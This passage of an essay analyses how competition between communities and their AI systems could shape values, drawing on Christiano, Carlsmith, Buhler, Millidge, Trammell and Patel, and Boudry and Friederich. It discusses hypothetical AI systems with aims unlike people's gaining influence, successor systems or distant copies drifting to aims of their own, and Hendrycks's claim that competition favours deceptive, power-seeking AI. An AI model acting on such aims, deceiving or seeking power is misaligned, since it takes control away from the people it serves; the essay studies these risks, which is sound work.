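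Communities might also share many of the same values, because agents running on the same language model tend to behave alike. If hundreds of communities took their AI systems from three or four companies, competition would have few differences to act on.

### Leaving, and finding somewhere to go

The freedom to leave a community protects people only if another community will take them. When newcomers can work, a growing community has a reason to welcome them. If AI does the work, each new member of any community leaves less for the rest, as in a group that lives off an oil field. Communities would then compete for people who bring wealth and turn away others. If everyone owned a share of wealth that they could take with them, communities would have a reason to attract ordinary people again.

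In a December 2025 talk, the AI researcher Beren Millidge suggested that a tolerant community could grow by attracting members. He described liberalism as a value that snowballs, because people with very different aims can all join a society that lets them live as they like within broad limits, and he noted that liberal societies outcompeted most others in the 18th and 19th centuries. His argument fits the models of migration, but those societies also industrialised first and conquered much of the world, so their success is weak evidence that attraction alone makes a society grow.

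Wealth can move more easily than people, and high returns would make it move faster. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal holdings in two countries, one of which raises its tax on capital. If the investor puts all new investment into the other country, the holdings there become twice as large as those in the taxing country in around a decade at a 5% return, and in no more than a year at a 100% return. Machines that need no skilled workers could also go anywhere, including international waters and space. A community that taxed wealth to support its people could therefore lose ground even if nobody left it.

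Departures would also make the frugal community more committed to saving, because the people who want to spend more would leave first. Harpending and Cochran similarly argued that the Amish become more Amish as others leave. If the departure rate fell from 0.5% to 0.1% a year, the frugal community's long-run share at a 5% return would rise from 75% to 95%.

### Norms that machines enforce

Norms that rest on punishment are fragile in the models because punishing others leaves the punisher worse off. AI systems that watched for breaches and applied penalties automatically would remove most of that burden. Almost any norm could then last, whether it required people to share food or forbade them to read. Newcomers would comply immediately, so communities could keep different rules despite heavy migration.

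If enforcement made communities more culturally distinct from one another, competition between them would have more influence on which norms spread. Between neighbouring countries, where cultural FST is about 0.08, a helping norm spreads only if its net benefit to the group is at least 11.5 times the individual's loss. If enforcement raised FST to 0.9, a net benefit of 0.11 times the loss would be enough. Communities could then gain ground by demanding large sacrifices for slight advantages, such as making members live on very little so that the community could reinvest a few per cent more.

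The freedom to leave is the main check on such demands, because a community that makes its members miserable loses them. That check fails if the systems that enforce the rules can also stop people from learning about life elsewhere, or if no other community will take them in.

AI could also let a community bind future generations to its norms. Family fortunes have usually ended when some heir spent them, which has kept wealth from concentrating indefinitely. Trammell and Patel expect people to invest in better ways of committing their heirs to save, and they note that AI systems may be able to commit to a policy more easily than people can. A community could hand its savings to an AI system with instructions never to spend more than a tenth of the income, so that thrift would survive even if the founders' descendants wanted to abandon it.

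### Can good communities adopt any winning strategy?

The case for optimism is that a community's final aims need not affect how well it competes. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) describes the assumption that, for any strategy an AI system with aims different from people's could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people of similar size has an analogous strategy that works about as well. The group can decide later what to do with the influence it gains.

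Suppose that such AI systems control 1% of the world's resources and people control 99%. If people divided into 99 groups with 1% each, all as good at gaining influence as the AI systems, then by symmetry each group should end up with as much as the AI systems do, and people would still have 99%. The growth example fits this reasoning. The frugal community's wealth would grow by 4.5% a year whether it wanted to build cathedrals, relieve suffering or make paperclips, so competition there selects for patience but not for any particular final aim.

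Christiano thinks the assumption is a good approximation but not strictly true, and he lists eleven ways it could fail. People need food, air and safety, so someone who cares only about paperclips can threaten them with a plague that would not hurt him. A reckless minority can threaten to destroy everything unless it gets half, and the majority gains nothing by making the same threat. People may be easier to persuade of simple ideologies than of subtle values. Agents with simple, explicit aims may also find it easier to compromise and act together.

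People also want things other than influence. If the AI systems with 1% of resources spent all of them on gaining influence and people spent only a tenth of theirs on it, the systems would end up with about 9% of the influence. Christiano considers this a one-time advantage. But in the growth example, the community that spends half its income loses ground every year, so the advantage recurs unless spending stops rising with income.

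Wei Dai argued in a reply to the essay that people make many mistakes in pursuing their own aims, and that an AI system that respects those mistakes will do worse than one that understands what its user really wants. Other AI systems could exploit the mistakes.

### Values that no bargain can restrain

Carlsmith separates the work people do from the aims that direct it. He thinks people will be hopelessly uncompetitive as workers, but they could direct capable AI systems, just as a parent who can't fight can hire a guard to protect her children. He then asks whether good aims would still be at a disadvantage.

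Some competition hurts everyone who takes part. For example, two communities may race to settle space and waste much of what they find, although both would prefer to go slowly. They can avoid this by making a binding agreement, which AI might make easier. Carlsmith describes a harder case, in which a rival with "locust-like" values wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Such a rival has no reason to agree to go slowly, because it values the fast consumption that the agreement would prevent.

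Locusts gain an advantage only where burning resources uses up more than it wins. Suppose that burning one galaxy as fuel wins, on average, two others that a rival would have reached first. Locusts would burn it, and so would a community that wants to use galaxies. If burning it won only half a galaxy on average, locusts would still burn it, but the other community would not.

The size of this edge depends on unsettled physics. Instructions to create happy lives after arrival would add very little to a space probe's load. If they slowed the probe by one part in a trillion, it would be about a hundredth of a light year behind after ten billion light years. But a rival that gained 1% in speed by burning all its resources would be 100 million light years ahead over the same distance, and would reach nearly every galaxy first. The race would eventually end, because the expansion of the universe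 puts most galaxies out of reach. A patient community could compete as hard as its rivals while speed mattered and then start using its resources, provided it kept its aims in the meantime.

According to the "grabby values selection thesis" in *What values will control the Future?* (Buhler, 2023), some values lead their holders to expand more than others, so the most powerful civilisations should tend to hold those values. For example, people who worry about causing suffering would spend time working out how to settle space safely, while people who care only about creating happiness could start immediately. Selection can happen between civilisations or among the groups inside one, and Buhler expects selection among groups to matter far more unless some set of values becomes fixed early.

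Buhler calls the thesis trivially true but is uncertain how strong the effect is. Both can hold because, in the Price equation, the effect of selection depends on the covariance between values and growth. This covariance is positive for values that speed up expansion, but it is small if nearly every serious competitor expands first and pursues its other aims later, since their growth then differs little. People who worry about suffering might then fall a few decades behind while they deliberate, a delay that could lose them a race between neighbours but be negligible in one lasting billions of years.

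Locust-like values also can't win unless somebody holds them. Carlsmith concedes that he chose this rival because it is the one a good community could not bargain with. However, he sees a pull towards milder versions of these values, because groups that first value growth as a means and then come to value it for its own sake may do better than groups that don't. The frugal community could change in this way over two centuries without anyone deciding that it should.

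He is also unsure how bad a world of locusts would be. They would need great intelligence to build spaceships and fight one another. If any mind that can model itself is conscious, their world would contain a lot of consciousness, and continuing competition might keep it varied. But he thinks it plausible that unconstrained competition would be very bad, and that nobody should simply let it happen.

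### The dangers of preventing it

If no agreement can restrain a rival, the remaining option is to stop it from arising or growing. Carlsmith mentions bans on creating agents with locust-like values, and limits on reproduction, space settlement and military power. He finds these measures frightening, and compares them to Cronus eating his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. Controls intended to be wise might lead to tyranny, or to a world that no longer learns or experiments. He still thinks the best futures would require a good deal of constraint on competition, at least where locust-like values are concerned.

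The models suggest another problem with a single enforcer. A body strong enough to restrain every community would have no rival, and Turchin predicts that elites without rivals become selfish and despotic. The evidence for that prediction is mixed, but if it is right, an institution that controlled all the machines would be dangerous.

Controls can also change which trait selection favours without ending selection. Trammell and Patel propose steep taxes on large fortunes, and consider making rich people spend a minimum share of their wealth each year. If such measures permanently capped the ratio of the highest income to the median, saving would no longer determine who predominates in the long run. They point out that people with the highest birth rates might then predominate after all. Kaufmann's forecast would again depend on whether groups with large families kept their children as members.

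### Careless successors

A community that plans to compete now and pursue its aims later has to pass those aims on to each new generation of AI systems. This is easy when it copies software exactly, because error-correcting codes catch nearly all accidental changes, but harder when it designs a better system, because someone has to check that the new system will pursue the same aims. Communities that skip this check can expand faster, and people who don't mind what their successors value have the least reason to do it. If that advantage persists, competition will continue to shape values instead of leaving each community free to keep its original ones.

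In the growth model, suppose that carefully checking successors' aims cuts a community's growth from 4.5% a year to 4.25%, so a careless rival grows 0.25 points faster. If 0.5% of the rival's wealth passes each year to successors with different aims, its founders' own aims lose ground, because that loss is larger than the growth advantage. They gain ground only if less than 0.25% a year passes to such successors. Indifference to what successors value can therefore spread even when the indifferent founders' other values do not.

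Colonies offer a rough parallel. Many broke away from the countries that founded them, and some became powerful enough to spread much of their founders' culture. But a country that wanted loyal colonies gained less from this than one that was content for its language and customs to spread.

Speed should matter most where there is new territory or a new technology to exploit. In a settled region with fixed resources, the average community cannot grow, and one that loses control of its successors has less chance of making up the loss by expanding. Careful communities should therefore do relatively well once these opportunities are used up, unless careless ones have already taken everything.

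### Can competition produce decent values?

Millidge is more hopeful, because he thinks that fierce competition produced human values. People who cooperate beat people who don't, which favoured friendship and kindness, while anger and envy helped people to punish cheats and keep anyone from becoming too powerful. He expects competing AI systems to develop something similar, but they must have roughly equal power, be able to trade for mutual benefit, communicate well and remember one another's conduct. Cheating must remain possible, or rules against it would have no purpose. The systems must also lack the computing power to work out in every case whether cheating would benefit them, because otherwise they would calculate instead of following rules such as "do not steal".

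The models support part of this, repeatedly showing that competition between groups can spread cooperation within them. But in the models, cooperation extends to people whose help makes a difference. Turchin's kings needed dukes' cooperation more than peasants', and people who neither work nor fight might be in a weaker position than peasants were. Growth through reinvestment also undermines the condition of roughly equal power, since one community in the example became 55 times as rich as the other.

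Millidge points out that plankton in the open ocean have remained extremely diverse despite fierce competition. When one type becomes common, others evolve to exploit its weaknesses, and rarer types gain. Smaller communities could similarly gain ground by allying against the largest or specialising in what it does badly. The growth example leaves out such responses, so it may exaggerate how far one community can pull ahead.

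Perfect monitoring would remove one of Millidge's conditions. AI systems may be able to read one another's internal states, which would make deception nearly impossible and cooperation much easier. Honesty and loyalty would then no longer be useful, since nobody could cheat. Millidge thinks this might be a good outcome, but people who value honesty for its own sake would have to preserve it even though it gave them no competitive advantage.

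AI could also weaken the selection that Turchin describes. Millidge argues that empires stopped growing because rulers such as the pharaohs had to rely on generals who might seize the throne and officials who might keep the taxes. An AI system could send out copies of itself instead. Large societies would then have less need for honest officials and trust between strangers, and competition would no longer reward the ultrasocial norms that produced them. The problem would return over interstellar distances, because messages would take years to arrive. Distant copies would have to act alone and might develop aims of their own.

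### Selection with a breeder

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich question whether selection would produce selfish AI systems. They are replying to the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argued in 2023 that competition among companies and governments will favour deceptive, power-seeking AI systems. They accept that AI development meets the minimal conditions for natural selection, which are variation, inheritance and differences in success. But dog breeding meets the same conditions, and it has made many dogs meek and obedient, because which traits spread depends on what the breeders want.

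Boudry and Friederich distinguish blind selection from selection by people who can foresee results. At present, people decide which AI systems to develop, release or withdraw. Competition between airlines did not make flying more dangerous, because passengers cared about safety and regulators enforced it. They also note that engineers borrow ideas freely from one another's systems, so there are no separate lines of descent for selection to act on over many generations. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems which copied themselves without supervision and competed for resources would be very dangerous.

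This is a good reply to the claim that companies will breed selfish AI systems without meaning to. It does less to answer the question about communities, because nobody breeds communities. A town may carefully choose gentle, honest AI systems and still lose its share of the world's wealth to a town that chose ruthless ones. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that armies would select for lethal systems and that some people have bred vicious dogs. If attack is easier than defence, competition would decide which communities remain to choose AI systems at all.

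Communities that can see a race will leave all of them worse off could also agree on rules before it starts, as the airlines' regulators did across borders. And because communities can copy designs from one another, a safer design that costs nothing extra can spread to all of them without displacing any.

### What a value costs

Competition has no direct effect on values that make no difference to a community's growth. If two communities grow at the same rate and only one sings in Welsh, the covariance between growth and singing in Welsh is zero. The same goes for styles of mourning, ideas of beauty and most beliefs about what to do with the universe once competition ends. Such values can still spread by hitch-hiking, as Rowthorn's hypothetical gene did, if the communities that hold them happen to save more. Which of them become common then depends on history. They may also drift, or change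 with the habits of whichever AI systems teach the children.

Many values cost money to uphold, and the cost holds a community back more if it grows with income. Suppose a community earns 5% a year on its wealth and spends a tenth of its first year's income on caring for people who can't support themselves, then the same amount every year after. It will never be more than about 10% poorer than a rival that spends nothing. If it instead spends a tenth of each year's income, it grows half a percentage point slower, and after 200 years the rival is 2.7 times as rich. At a 30% return, it grows 3 points slower, and the rival is about 400 times as rich over the same period.

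A commitment to feed, house and look after a stable human population could therefore survive intense competition, since it would take a shrinking share of a growing income. So could a commitment to keep a language alive or maintain old buildings. An ambition to devote a fixed share of all resources to art, or to convert each new star system into happy lives as soon as possible, would lose ground until expansion ended. A commitment to care for everyone also becomes more expensive if the population grows as fast as the economy, which is easy to imagine if some people are digital and can copy themselves.

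It is harder to estimate how much a community loses by forbidding something, because the loss depends on what other communities do. A rule against lying is a small disadvantage among communities that punish liars and a larger one among those that don't. A rule against striking first is almost no disadvantage where defence is easy, but it may lead to a community's destruction where attack is easy.
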